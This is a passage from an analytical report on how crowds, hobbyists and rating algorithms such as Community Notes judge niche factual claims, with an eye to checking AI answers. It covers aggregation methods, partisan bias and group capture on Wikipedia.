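The scientists agreed with each other somewhat less than the journalists did, but by the calculation above, this lowers the highest score a crowd could reach by only a few hundredths, so it cannot account for most of the gap. The experts' written explanations suggest a better reason. The journalists gave weight to a publication's reputation, while the scientists looked at the evidence and whether the claims were accurate. A layperson can recognise a respected newspaper more easily than a misread climate study. With only three experts of each kind, the exact numbers are uncertain, and one scientist, whose background was partly in economics, agreed least with the other two.

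A model from Resnick and colleagues helps explain such gaps. It treats each rating as a combination of the truth, an error shared by the rater's whole group and an error peculiar to that rater. Averaging removes only the individual error. In their experiment, the ratings of two random laypeople who had searched for evidence correlated at 0.47, but the averages of two groups of 18 correlated at 0.94, so almost all the individual error had gone. Adding more people would not reduce the shared error, which on a specialised subject may simply be that nobody in the crowd knows the answer.

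The journalism students did no better than the freelancers, so a related education was not enough. Knowing a subject well may not be enough to judge an unfamiliar source either. Resnick and colleagues cite research in which journalists looked up what others said about an article and its author, while history professors focused on signs within the article and judged it less well.

### Hobbyists who identify species

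Species identification resembles checking long-tail claims because there are thousands of possible answers, many of them obscure, and people who are good with one group of species may know nothing about another. *Crowdsourcing snake identification with online communities of professional herpetologists and avocational snake enthusiasts* is an unusually direct test of this skill, although it mixes hobbyists with professionals. It analyses 963 photographs and the answers of 250 people who each identified at least 80 of them. About 43% of the responses named the right species, and 13% were skips.

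Together the participants did much better than that. Their most common answer was wrong for only 16% of the photographs, although a majority named the right species for just 35%. The most common answer can be right with well under half the votes because wrong answers tend to scatter across many species. Requiring a majority would have discarded many correct identifications.

Scattered answers are also a useful warning. Photographs that fewer than a quarter of people identified correctly received 25 different answers on average, compared with 10 for those that more than three-quarters got right. But agreement can mislead, because for a few photographs many people gave the same wrong answer. For one rattlesnake, *Crotalus scutulatus*, 57 of 79 people named a similar species, *Crotalus oreganus*, and only nine were right.

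Identification errors depend on how easily people confuse a species with another, which is separate from how rare it is. *Community Science*, a study of small mammals on iNaturalist, a website where people post sightings and identify each other's, found negligible errors for species that are easy to tell apart. The highest error rate, about 20%, was for the northern flying squirrel, which is abundant but looks very similar to the southern flying squirrel. Rarity mainly affected whether anyone recorded a species at all. An outreach campaign produced new records of rare species that are easy to recognise, but none of rare species that are easy to confuse. For AI answers, this suggests that amateurs may judge a distinctive fact about an obscure car more reliably than a detail that differs between two popular versions of the same model.

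In two studies, experience did little to improve how accurately people identified species from pictures. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts* (2016), Austen, Bindemann and colleagues showed people pairs of bumblebee pictures from field guides and asked whether both showed the same species. Experts and non-experts were both right less than 60% of the time, not far above guessing. But the experts were more consistent when they saw the same pictures again, and more cautious about committing to an answer. In *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images* (2018), many of the same researchers tested people licensed to survey the great crested newt in Britain. All recognised the native species, but they often disagreed when sorting the photographs, and those with more experience were no more accurate.

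Some of these failures come from the photographs. *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* explains that identifying a snail usually takes several views of its shell, and that some slugs can only be identified by dissection. More volunteers would not help in such cases. The paper also describes volunteers confirming wrong suggestions from the site's AI, which tends to propose European or North American species even for animals seen in Brazil. An identification needs the support of only two users out of three to earn the site's "research-grade" label, so one person who agrees with the software too readily can help a wrong identification earn it.

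Professional records contain mistakes too. *Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist* cites a comparison of flowering plants in the southeastern United States in which museum specimens were misidentified slightly more often than iNaturalist observations, though the difference was not significant. When a hobbyist disagrees with an official source, the source may therefore be wrong.

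### How far this carries over to AI answers

The news experiments show that combining the ratings of many weak judges can produce a good judgment, but claims on niche subjects rarely have many judges. In the study by Resnick and colleagues, it took a group of four laypeople to match one journalist, even after the laypeople had searched for evidence. A claim about the Moskvitch 402 may reach only one or two people who know the car, so those people have to be accurate on their own.

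Laypeople would probably also do worse on AI answers than on news. A news article comes with a publisher's name and often a telling headline, whereas a chatbot's true and false statements look alike. The publisher's name helped only slightly in Allen and colleagues' experiment, raising the crowd's correlation with fact-checkers by 0.03 to 0.06. A bigger problem is that obscure subjects, like fresh news, have little coverage to check claims against, so the lower scores that Godel and colleagues reported may be the better guide.

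Enthusiasts avoid some of these problems. They may already know the answer or own the manual that contains it, and they can take as long as they need to check a fact about an old car. Checking a written fact can also be much easier than identifying a snake from one photograph, so the identification studies probably understate how well enthusiasts could do with documents at hand. But those studies show that several knowledgeable people can make the same mistake, especially about things that are easy to confuse.

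Enthusiasts would also have to be very accurate, because most statements in AI answers are true. Suppose 5 of 100 statements are false, and an enthusiast judges 90% of both the true and the false ones correctly. On average, that person would flag 4.5 false statements and 9.5 true ones, so about two-thirds of the flags would be mistaken. At 99% accuracy, only about one in six would be mistaken. Few people can be that accurate across a whole subject, but many could be on the parts they know best if they could skip the rest. The bumblebee experts' caution would help here.

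If the newt surveyors are typical, years of experience are a poor way to identify people who judge claims accurately. A developer could instead give each volunteer a mix of true and false statements it has already checked, including pairs that are easy to confuse. The results would show which parts of a subject each person judges reliably and whether they skip statements they can't judge.

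## Combining judgments when only a few people know the answer

When several people judge the same claim, a developer needs a rule for combining their verdicts. On niche facts, the people who know the answer are usually outnumbered, so the majority verdict can be wrong.

### Why majorities fail on niche facts

The classic argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). It assumes that people vote independently between two answers and that each person has the same probability p of choosing the right one. If p is above 0.5, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. At p = 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time in a group of 101 and about 99.9% of the time in a group of 1,001. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, point out that when p is below 0.5, a larger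 group is more likely to be wrong. At p = 0.45, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right less than 0.1% of the time.

People who know nothing about a question should be right about half the time, but a plausible wrong answer can make them do worse than that. McCoy and Prelec (2017) explain in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* that shallow information is often widely available, while only a few experts have the specialised information that contradicts it. For example, many people have heard of the Neuse, but few of the Little River.

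Suppose 100 people judge such a claim. Five know the subject and are right 95% of the time, while the other 95 are right 45% of the time. The expected number of correct votes is 5 × 0.95 + 95 × 0.45 = 47.5. The vote comes out right only about 27% of the time, wrong about 66%, and tied the rest. A majority of the five alone would be right about 99.9% of the time.

Choosing the right people therefore matters far more than having many of them. A majority vote among three of the experts would be right 99.3% of the time. If two of the five panel members came from the larger group, accuracy would fall to about 95%, no better than asking one expert. Schoenebeck and Tao note that asking people how confident they are does not always help. Someone who has always heard that the river is the Neuse may be as confident as the angler who fishes in the other river.

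### Weighting votes by accuracy

If a developer knew how accurate each person was, it could let everyone vote and weight the votes. For two answers that are equally likely beforehand, and people whose errors are independent, the best weight is the logarithm of a person's odds of being right:

weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

Someone who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, someone who is right half the time gets 0, and someone who is right 45% of the time gets −0.20. Suppose four of the five experts, who are right 95% of the time, call a statement false and one calls it true. Of the others, who are right 45% of the time, 35 call it false and 60 call it true. A simple vote accepts the statement by 61 to 39. In a weighted vote, the experts' net three votes for "false" contribute 3 × 2.94 = 8.8, which corresponds to odds of 6,859 to 1 that the statement is false. The others' net 25 votes for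 "true" have a negative weight, so they add another 5.0 in favour of "false".

Treating a person's vote as evidence for the opposite answer is risky, because someone who is right 45% of the time is hard to distinguish from someone who is right 55% of the time. Even after 100 test questions, a person's measured accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points. Ignoring people who score close to 50% is safer.

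### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Test questions with known answers are the simplest way to measure accuracy, but a developer may have few of them on an obscure subject. It can also learn something from how often people agree. Suppose two people are right with probabilities p and q, equally often on true and false statements, and make independent errors. The share of claims on which they agree, a, then satisfies

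2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

With three people there are three such equations and three unknowns, so we can work out how accurate each person is without looking up any answers. If Ann and Bob agree on 74% of claims, Ann and Carl on 66%, and Bob and Carl on 62%, then Ann is right 90% of the time, Bob 80% and Carl 70%.

The Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979, extends this idea to many people who have each judged only some of the claims. It works as follows:

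1. Give each claim a provisional probability of being true, usually the share of people who called it true.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and estimate each person's error rates on true statements and on false ones.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, one reliable person can outweigh two unreliable ones. Suppose someone with an estimated accuracy of 90% calls a claim false and two people with estimated accuracies of 60% call it true. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the claim is false are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

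Estimating two error rates for each person is useful because many people are better at one kind of judgment than the other. A cautious enthusiast might call half of all false statements false, but only 5% of true ones. A "false" judgment from this person multiplies the odds that the statement is false by 10 (0.5/0.05), while a "true" judgment multiplies the odds that it is true by only 1.9 (0.95/0.5).

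The method needs several people to judge each claim and many judgments from each person. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) measured how closely each volunteer's ratings followed the estimated quality of the notes. They calculated this separately for two random halves of each volunteer's ratings. The two results correlated at only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings, compared with 0.89 for those with at least 500. Only about 5% of the volunteers in this comparison had that many ratings. An owner of a Moskvitch 402 might never see 50 claims about the car, and accuracy on that car is weak evidence of accuracy on rivers.

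You can't tell from agreement alone whether people are usually right or usually wrong, even with plenty of data. Ann, Bob and Carl would agree just as often if they were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, because people who share the same wrong answers also agree. Dawid–Skene usually avoids this problem by starting from the crowd's votes, which assumes the crowd is better than chance. That assumption is false in the 100-person example. The five experts would agree with each other and often disagree with the majority, so the procedure would probably rate them as nearly always wrong. A few test questions with known answers would prevent this.

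Judging people by their agreement with the crowd can also change how they vote. In September 2022, Community Notes began basing volunteers' permission to write notes on how often their ratings matched the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained there moved closer to the centre. The service also changed owners and opened to more people that autumn, so the rule may not explain the whole shift. But a similar rule would be a bad idea for niche facts, because it would encourage the few people who know the answer to vote with those who don't.

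### Answers that are more popular than expected

The surprisingly popular rule can find a minority's correct answer without any record of who is reliable. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed it in their 2017 paper "A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem". Each person answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule then picks the answer that people gave more often than the group predicted.

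Suppose 30% of respondents say the river west of Goldsboro is the Little River and 70% say it is the Neuse. Those who say the Little River know that it is obscure and expect 34% of people to name it, while the others expect 14%. The average prediction is 0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 14% = 20%. The actual share, 30%, is higher than predicted, so the method picks the Little River even though most respondents said the Neuse.

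In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), Hosseini, Shah and colleagues illustrate the logic by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 90% of people would say yes if it were the capital, and 60% say yes even though it isn't. People who say yes expect 90% to say yes, and people who say no expect 60% to say yes. The average prediction is 78%, so the actual 60% is surprisingly low. A majority for yes is weak evidence because many people would say yes whether or not it was true.

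Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on US state capitals, general knowledge, art prices and photographs of skin lesions, which dermatologists judged benign or malignant. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. Hosseini and colleagues applied the idea to rankings. They asked 720 online workers to put sets of four in order, ranking countries by population, films by box-office earnings or paintings by price. Combining people's votes with their predictions gave better results than standard voting rules, even where the votes and the predictions were each no better than guesses. But the researchers tuned their method on 15 questions with known answers, which a developer may not have for an obscure subject.

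The mathematical guarantee applies to an infinitely large group who reason perfectly and share an accurate view of how common each piece of information is. Real groups can depart from this in several ways:

- Nobody knows the answer. The votes are then guesses, and whichever answer happens to exceed its prediction wins.
- The people who know misjudge how rare they are. If the 30% who named the Little River expected 70% to do so, the average prediction would rise to 30.8% and the Neuse would win.
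- The people who don't know think the question is close. If they expected 30% to name the Little River instead of 14%, the average would be 31.2%, and the Neuse would win again.
- The people who know are very rare. If only 5% know the answer and expect 20% to give it, the rule fails even if everyone else expects just 5%, because the average is 5.75%.

People often misjudge how many others share their answer. McCoy and Prelec cite a study in which about half the students asked were willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". The willing students expected 61% of others to agree to wear it, while those who refused expected 30%. Treating your own answer as a clue to other people's is reasonable, and the rule allows for some of this, but enthusiasts who mostly talk to each other may badly overestimate how many people know what they know.

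The rule is also unreliable with only five people. If one names the Little River and the predictions are as before, the average predicted share is 18% and the actual share is 20%, so the rule picks the Little River. With the same numbers, it would also pick a lone dissenter's wrong answer.

*Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2021) offers a version that is easier to answer. People write their own answer instead of choosing from a list, and name one answer they think others might give. The method assumes that people who understand a problem can often predict the common mistake, while people who make the mistake rarely predict the right answer. It uses this asymmetry to rank the answers. One question asked how many times a circle revolves as it rolls around another circle with three times its radius. Although 134 people answered 3 and only 16 gave the correct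 answer, 4, the method ranked 4 first. On another question, it found a correct answer that had 3 votes against 74.

Niche facts often have the same asymmetry. An angler who knows that the Little River is west of Goldsboro can probably guess that others will say the Neuse. But the method needs enough people to reveal a pattern, and it may not work when each wrong answer is a different random guess.

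### The formula behind Community Notes

Community Notes estimates how helpful a note is by predicting how each volunteer will rate it:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater intercept measures how generous a volunteer is. The rater factor places the volunteer on a largely political scale of viewpoints, and the note factor shows which end of that scale the note appeals to. The note intercept measures the approval that those terms don't explain. According to Alimohammadi and colleagues, the basic algorithm shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.4 and marks it "not helpful" if it is below −0.05. The live system has further conditions.

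The program chooses the values that give the smallest total of squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty as 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. The heavier penalty on intercepts makes this a bridging algorithm. Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, and ten equally generous volunteers with a rater factor of 1 all call a note helpful. The formula has to explain the remaining 0.8. Putting all of it in the note intercept adds a penalty of 0.15 × 0.8² = 0.096, while putting it all in the note factor adds only 0.03 × 0.8² = 0.019. The split with the smallest penalty puts 0.67 in the factor and 0.13 in the intercept, so the intercept falls far short of 0.4. If volunteers with a rater factor of −1 also call the note helpful, the note factor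 cannot explain both groups' ratings, and the intercept has to rise.

The penalty also pulls notes with few ratings towards zero. Goyal and colleagues show that, with the other terms held fixed,

note intercept = sum of adjusted ratings/(number of ratings + penalty)

An adjusted rating is a rating minus the model's other terms. A penalty of 0.15 would barely pull a note's intercept toward zero. But Goyal and colleagues multiply the penalty on one of their rater terms by the average number of ratings per rater. The notes in Chuai and colleagues' data had about 80 ratings each, so scaling the note penalty in the same way raises it to 0.15 × 80 = 12. Suppose every volunteer rates a note helpful and each adjusted rating is 0.8. Five ratings then give an intercept of 4/(5 + 12) = 0.24, ten give 8/(10 + 12) = 0.36, and twelve give 9.6/(12 + 12) = 0.40, which is just enough for X to show the note.

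This simplified calculation is close to what happens in practice. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note generally needs at least 10 ratings before X shows it and at least 5 before X marks it "not helpful". In June 2026, 54% of the undecided notes had fewer than 10 ratings.

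Volunteers have no opposing camps on a claim about an engine size, so the factor term would be close to zero. The formula then becomes an average that counts every rater equally and shrinks when there are few raters. In the 100-person example, a correct note would on average get (47.5 − 20)/112 = 0.25 if everyone who judged it correctly called it helpful and the rest called it not helpful. If only the five experts rated it and all called it helpful, it would get 0.24. X would not show the note in either case. Some of the experts' ratings might not count, since a new volunteer has to make at least 10 ratings before the system may use them, according to Community Notes.

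Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to volunteers whose past ratings tracked note quality. In tests on 45 million ratings from 2024, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. They measured accuracy against each model's own later estimates, so a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also score well. But their version also did better on simulated data, where they knew the true quality of each note. However, a volunteer at the 99th percentile counts only 1.45 times as much as under the existing system, which is too little for a handful of experts to outweigh the other volunteers.

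Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more weight to volunteers whose ratings stay close to the formula's predictions for them, even if those volunteers disagree with the majority. Their method predicted new ratings better than the existing system did. Goyal and colleagues object that such weights favour predictable people, including strict partisans and those who call every note helpful. Their objection is persuasive for fact-checking, because a method can predict people's votes well without identifying who is right.

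X also uses a form of the surprisingly popular idea. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes a higher threshold for notes that get unexpectedly many "Incorrect" ratings from people unlikely to give them. The system bases its expectations on the volunteers' records, so nobody has to make predictions. A similar check could be useful for niche facts when an enthusiast who rarely objects does so.

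### How stable the verdicts are

X keeps updating a note's score as new ratings arrive, so a note can disappear after readers have seen it. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of 43,782 notes displayed between November 2022 and June 2024 later lost their helpful status. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to disappear, while notes on posts about science or the economy were less likely to.

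Displaying notes increased the number of ratings by 17% for those that stayed up and by 90% for those that later disappeared. People who usually agreed with a note's author became more supportive, and people who usually disagreed became more negative. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the post-display ratings from people who usually disagreed, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that polarised rating, more than poor quality, explains why those notes disappeared.

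They did not check whether the lost notes were accurate, though, and chance probably explains some of the losses. X shows a note as soon as its score crosses the threshold, which sometimes happens because the first few raters were unusually favourable. In the calculation above, a note with twelve "helpful" ratings just reaches 0.40. One "not helpful" rating lowers it to 9.4/25 = 0.38, and the note disappears. Corrections on niche subjects should provoke less partisan voting, but they would get few ratings, so their scores would often be this close to the threshold.

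### Which rule suits a claim that five people can judge

| Rule | What it needs | With five knowledgeable judges |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Judges who are each right more than half the time | Works well if someone has chosen the judges carefully |
| Log-odds weights | Each judge's accuracy, from test questions | Works well, and one judge can outweigh several weaker ones |
| Dawid–Skene | Many claims that the same people have judged | Works only if the five judge many claims together |
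| Surprisingly popular | A large group and good predictions of others' answers | Too easily swayed by one dissenter |
| Bridging | About 10 ratings, from people with different viewpoints | Usually leaves the claim undecided |

For most long-tail claims, it is therefore best to test people first and then combine the votes of those who pass, using log-odds weights or a simple majority. Few judges are needed. Suppose 5% of the statements in AI answers are false, so the odds that a statement is false are 1 to 19. If a judge with 95% accuracy calls it false, the odds rise 19-fold to even. A second, independent judge with the same accuracy who agrees raises them to 19 to 1, a 95% probability, and a third raises them to 361 to 1, or 99.7%. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the developer should ask someone else.

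Judges could also name the wrong answer they think most people would give, as in Kong and colleagues' method. Five replies are too few to rank answers this way, but if a dissenter can say which mistake others are making and where it comes from, adjudicators can check that explanation.

These odds depend on the judges making independent errors, but five members of one club may all have learned the same error from the same book. Suppose such shared mistakes make all five reject 2% of true statements. Among 1,000 statements, of which 50 are false, they would unanimously reject 19 of the 950 true ones. Even if they also caught all 50 false ones, more than a quarter of their unanimous rejections would be mistaken. A developer should ask judges for their sources and look for people who rely on different ones.

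## Partisan judgment and control by small groups

Besides relying on the same mistaken source, judges can share a loyalty, which tends to make their errors favour the same side. Most of the evidence comes from American politics, because researchers can estimate which party an X user supports and X publishes the ratings behind Community Notes.

### Who corrects whom

Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch, a small pilot on what was then Twitter. In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022), Allen, Martel and Rand studied whether Birdwatch volunteers called a tweet misleading and whether other volunteers found their notes helpful. The politics of the people involved predicted both judgments far better than the content of the tweet or note did. Volunteers tended to write critical notes about the other party's tweets and to rate the other party's notes as unhelpful. Yet professional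 fact-checkers who reviewed a small sample of the flagged tweets agreed that most were misleading, so partisans may find real errors even when they look for them on only one side.

A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts that person followed. Among the notes that volunteers rated helpful, 2.3 times as many were on posts by Republicans as on posts by Democrats. The gap was widest on health, where Republicans had written 82% of the flagged posts, and narrowest on the economy, at 64%.

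The figure of 2.3 is the product of two smaller ratios. Volunteers proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republican posts, and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to earn a helpful rating (10.4% against 6.8%). Bias among volunteers could easily explain the first ratio, but Renault and colleagues argue that it cannot explain the second, because the bridging algorithm rejects notes that only one side likes. For example, volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, but only 13 were rated helpful. Notes on Republican posts failed less often, whereas they should have failed more often if Democrats had been attacking those posts without good reason.

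Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans simply post more. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats posted more, even after Elon Musk bought the site. However, this check counts posts rather than views, and volunteers are more likely to notice posts that spread widely. Deleted posts may also distort the comparison. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti warn in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2025) that users often delete posts that receive a helpful note, which removes them from later samples. If one party's supporters delete these posts more often, their share of the flagged posts will look too small.

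The second gap could also arise if people on the right are more willing than people on the left to approve notes against their own side. A note needs approval from people on the same side as whoever wrote the post. Suppose people on the right approve 30% of sound notes against their own side and people on the left approve 20%. Notes on Republican posts would then succeed 1.5 times as often as notes on Democratic posts, even if both parties posted equally many falsehoods. Renault and colleagues do not test this explanation.

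Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) largely avoid the problem in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. They had politically balanced groups of laypeople judge the quality of news sites, and also tried using only Republicans' judgments. By either measure, Twitter users who had shared pro-Trump hashtags linked to more low-quality sites than users who had shared pro-Biden ones. So the best-supported explanation for at least part of the gap is a real difference in what people post, though 2.3 is a poor estimate of the size of that difference.

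An AI developer would face the same ambiguity if it relied on complaints. If users submitted twice as many corrections to answers about Croatian history as to answers about Serbian history, the model might be less accurate about Croatia, or more Croatians might be complaining. Sending Croatian and Serbian reviewers a random sample of answers on both subjects would remove bias in the choice of what to check, but the developer would still have to deal with biased verdicts.

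### What one political dimension misses

The bridging algorithm corrects for raters' viewpoints, but it infers those viewpoints from the ratings alone, so its viewpoint scale could reflect an unimportant difference between volunteers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the scale with independent estimates of users' politics in 13 countries and found that it closely follows each country's main political divide. In Japan and Brazil, that divide also involves attitudes towards elites.

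This makes it hard to publish notes on the subjects that divide people most. In data from June 2026, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27% of notes about scams and fraud but only 7% of notes about immigration. The status "needs more ratings" hides some of these disputes. According to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, it includes notes the system blocked because their early ratings split sharply along ideological lines.

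In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether a single dimension captures the disagreement. They refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings, giving each volunteer and note two positions instead of one, and checked whether the second dimension helped predict ratings the model had not seen. On a smaller, later set of ratings, it reduced the typical error by 6%, about a quarter of the improvement from the first dimension, while a third dimension added almost nothing. They also estimated volunteers' positions without using any notes on COVID or Ukraine. Those positions still predicted how the same people rated notes on both topics, so the model had captured something about the raters as well as the subjects.

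The first dimension appears to separate left from right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest from its center. This interpretation is less certain than the dimension itself, since they did not measure trust directly and part of the pattern may reflect differences between regions or languages.

The second dimension is strongly related to what X publishes. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful. Adding a dimension to the model would not get them published, because their estimated helpfulness was low with or without it. X would also have to change its rule,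 and it is not obvious whether it should require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or accept agreement across either one, which would be more lenient.

### How much a few raters can change

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million Community Notes ratings by 1.3 million people and found that 20% of the raters supplied about 80% of the ratings. These frequent raters also returned to notes on the same people's posts more often than expected by chance.

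The researchers then reran X's published algorithm without the busiest raters. Removing ten of them caused 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes, or 3%, to no longer be displayed. Another 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" status. A few people can therefore have a large effect on which notes are displayed, but this does not show that they were pushing the results in a particular direction. Removing anyone's ratings can drop a borderline note below the threshold, and Nudo and colleagues did not compare the effect with removing the same number of ratings at random. They also let the algorithm rescore old notes, whose status X normally locks after two weeks.

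The busiest raters seemed more partisan. Nudo and colleagues scored people by whether they approved of notes against Republicans or against Democrats, and the most active tenth fell into two widely separated camps, the larger of which leaned Republican. The measure is flawed because, if Republicans post more falsehoods, a volunteer who cares only about accuracy will approve more notes against them and be scored as leaning Democratic. This flaw makes the busiest group's Republican lean more striking, and that lean is evidence against blaming the party gap on a few busy Democrats.

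A group that sets out to block notes could do more damage. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's algorithm on artificial notes whose true helpfulness they knew. A hostile minority of 5% to 20% of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. X filters out people whose ratings often differ from the final outcome, but a large enough group can change the outcomes and so pass the filter.

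Even with only honest raters, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in simulations with realistic numbers of ratings. In a simpler test where every rater judged every note, it missed only about 1%. The simulated raters follow simple rules, so the percentages may not apply to X. But the results suggest that sparse ratings, which are likely on niche subjects, are a serious weakness. The size of the group also matters, because 5% of X's raters would be about 65,000 people, while 5% of the checkers in a hobby with 40 active ones would be two.

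Some influencers have tried to sway the ratings that notes receive. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), by researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, describes one who told more than 100,000 followers to vote down a note correcting a claim that Hurricane Milton was "manufactured". The note received a surge of unhelpful ratings within an hour and then disappeared. Another influencer made 24 such appeals in 2024, and half of the posts concerned no longer have notes, although the appeals may not be the cause. The researchers found no strong evidence of effective manipulation by foreign governments.

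### Whether agreement is worth the cost

Requiring raters to agree before a correction appears will sometimes block true corrections. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false rumour that one candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Volunteers wrote about fifty notes on it, but none appeared because raters could not agree, even though anyone could check the facts.

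The usual defence is that agreement earns trust from both sides. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* offers some support for this, in an experiment that compared notes with plain warnings from experts. The experiment included misleading posts that favoured the reader's own side, which partisans are most reluctant to doubt. Seeing a note instead of a warning made Trump supporters rate these posts as more misleading by 4.5 percentage points, and Biden supporters by 2.4. But a note also explains what is wrong, unlike a plain warning, and de la Fuente and colleagues report that this added context was the main reason for people's trust. The experiment did not test whether people would trust an equally clear note that only one side had approved.

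De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that confidence in Community Notes would fall if notes appeared more often on controversial posts. That is plausible but untested, and it matters less to an AI developer than to X. X puts a note under a named person's post, where supporters will see it as an attack, whereas a developer can quietly fix a wrong vote count. The developer can accept a correction because an official record confirms it, even if half the raters object. Cross-party agreement is more useful where records leave room for interpretation, since a model that adopts one party's reading may lose the other party's trust.

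Working together before voting may reduce the conflict. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) reports an online experiment in which people rated notes on political posts as more helpful when teams wrote them than when individuals did. Politically mixed teams did better on Republican posts, but the mix made no difference on Democratic ones. The advantage of teamwork shrank when members knew each other's politics, so a developer that pairs enthusiasts from rival camps should probably not reveal which camp each person belongs to.

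### Two disputes on Wikipedia

The people who know the most about a niche subject may themselves be a faction. Wikipedia illustrates this risk because it leaves most decisions to whichever volunteers turn up.

From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia. Administrators are volunteers who can delete pages and block other users. The group gave articles a far-right slant, particularly on the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. The article on Jasenovac, the movement's largest concentration camp, called it a "collection camp" and a "labour camp" and played down the number of victims. Editors who objected had their changes undone or were blocked.

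Croatian newspapers reported the problem in 2013, and the education minister advised students not to use the site. But the administrators kept their positions for years, because Wikipedia's language editions largely govern themselves and many of the administrators' critics had left or could no longer edit. In late 2020, volunteers from across Wikimedia's projects banned the most influential administrator. The following year, an outside expert commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, concluded that the group had deliberately distorted the content.

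Serbian Wikipedia was similar in size to the Croatian edition and faced similar pressures, but it largely escaped a takeover. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill compared the two in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, using interviews with people involved. They suggest three reasons the Croatian edition was taken over: it was an attractive target, it was slow to open positions of power to newcomers, and it relied on personal relationships more than formal rules. Comparing two cases after the fact cannot prove which of these mattered, but a developer can control the last two when it sets up a panel of enthusiasts.

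The second dispute concerns the English edition, which has many more editors. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein argued that a group of committed editors had spent a decade promoting a Polish nationalist version of events. They said articles exaggerated how many Poles had rescued Jews, minimised Polish antisemitism and overstated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis. They examined 25 articles and nearly 300 discussion and administrative pages, and interviewed editors. They found that the group relied on weak sources and wore down opponents in long arguments. Administrators who did not know the history tended to punish rudeness but leave false statements alone.

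The accused editors rejected this. One of them, the sociologist Piotr Konieczny, replied that the essay misrepresented the editing record and presented ordinary disagreements as a conspiracy. He also objected that it relied on the account of a banned editor who had been their main opponent. That editor had kept using false accounts after the ban, so the other side could also be called organised.

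Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers that settles serious disputes, opened a case on its own initiative after the essay appeared. It barred several editors from the subject, including people from opposing sides. The bans support the complaint that some editors had behaved badly but do not settle who was right about the history, because the committee rules only on conduct. Its most relevant measure for checking facts is its 2019 requirement that articles on the subject use scholarly or similarly reputable sources.

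An official expert body would not have been neutral either. Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, a state institution with many historians, has long disputed Grabowski's research.

### Whether bridging can detect a niche dispute

A left–right scale will usually miss disputes of this kind. Suppose two car clubs disagree about which factory built a model first, and both have members from across the political spectrum. Thirty people rate the larger club's correction. Its 24 members call it helpful and the other club's 6 members do not. Politics cannot explain the split, so the note factor stays near zero. Using the previous section's simplified calculation, with an overall mean of 0.2 and a penalty of 12, the note's score is

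(24 × 0.8 − 6 × 0.2)/(30 + 12) = 0.43

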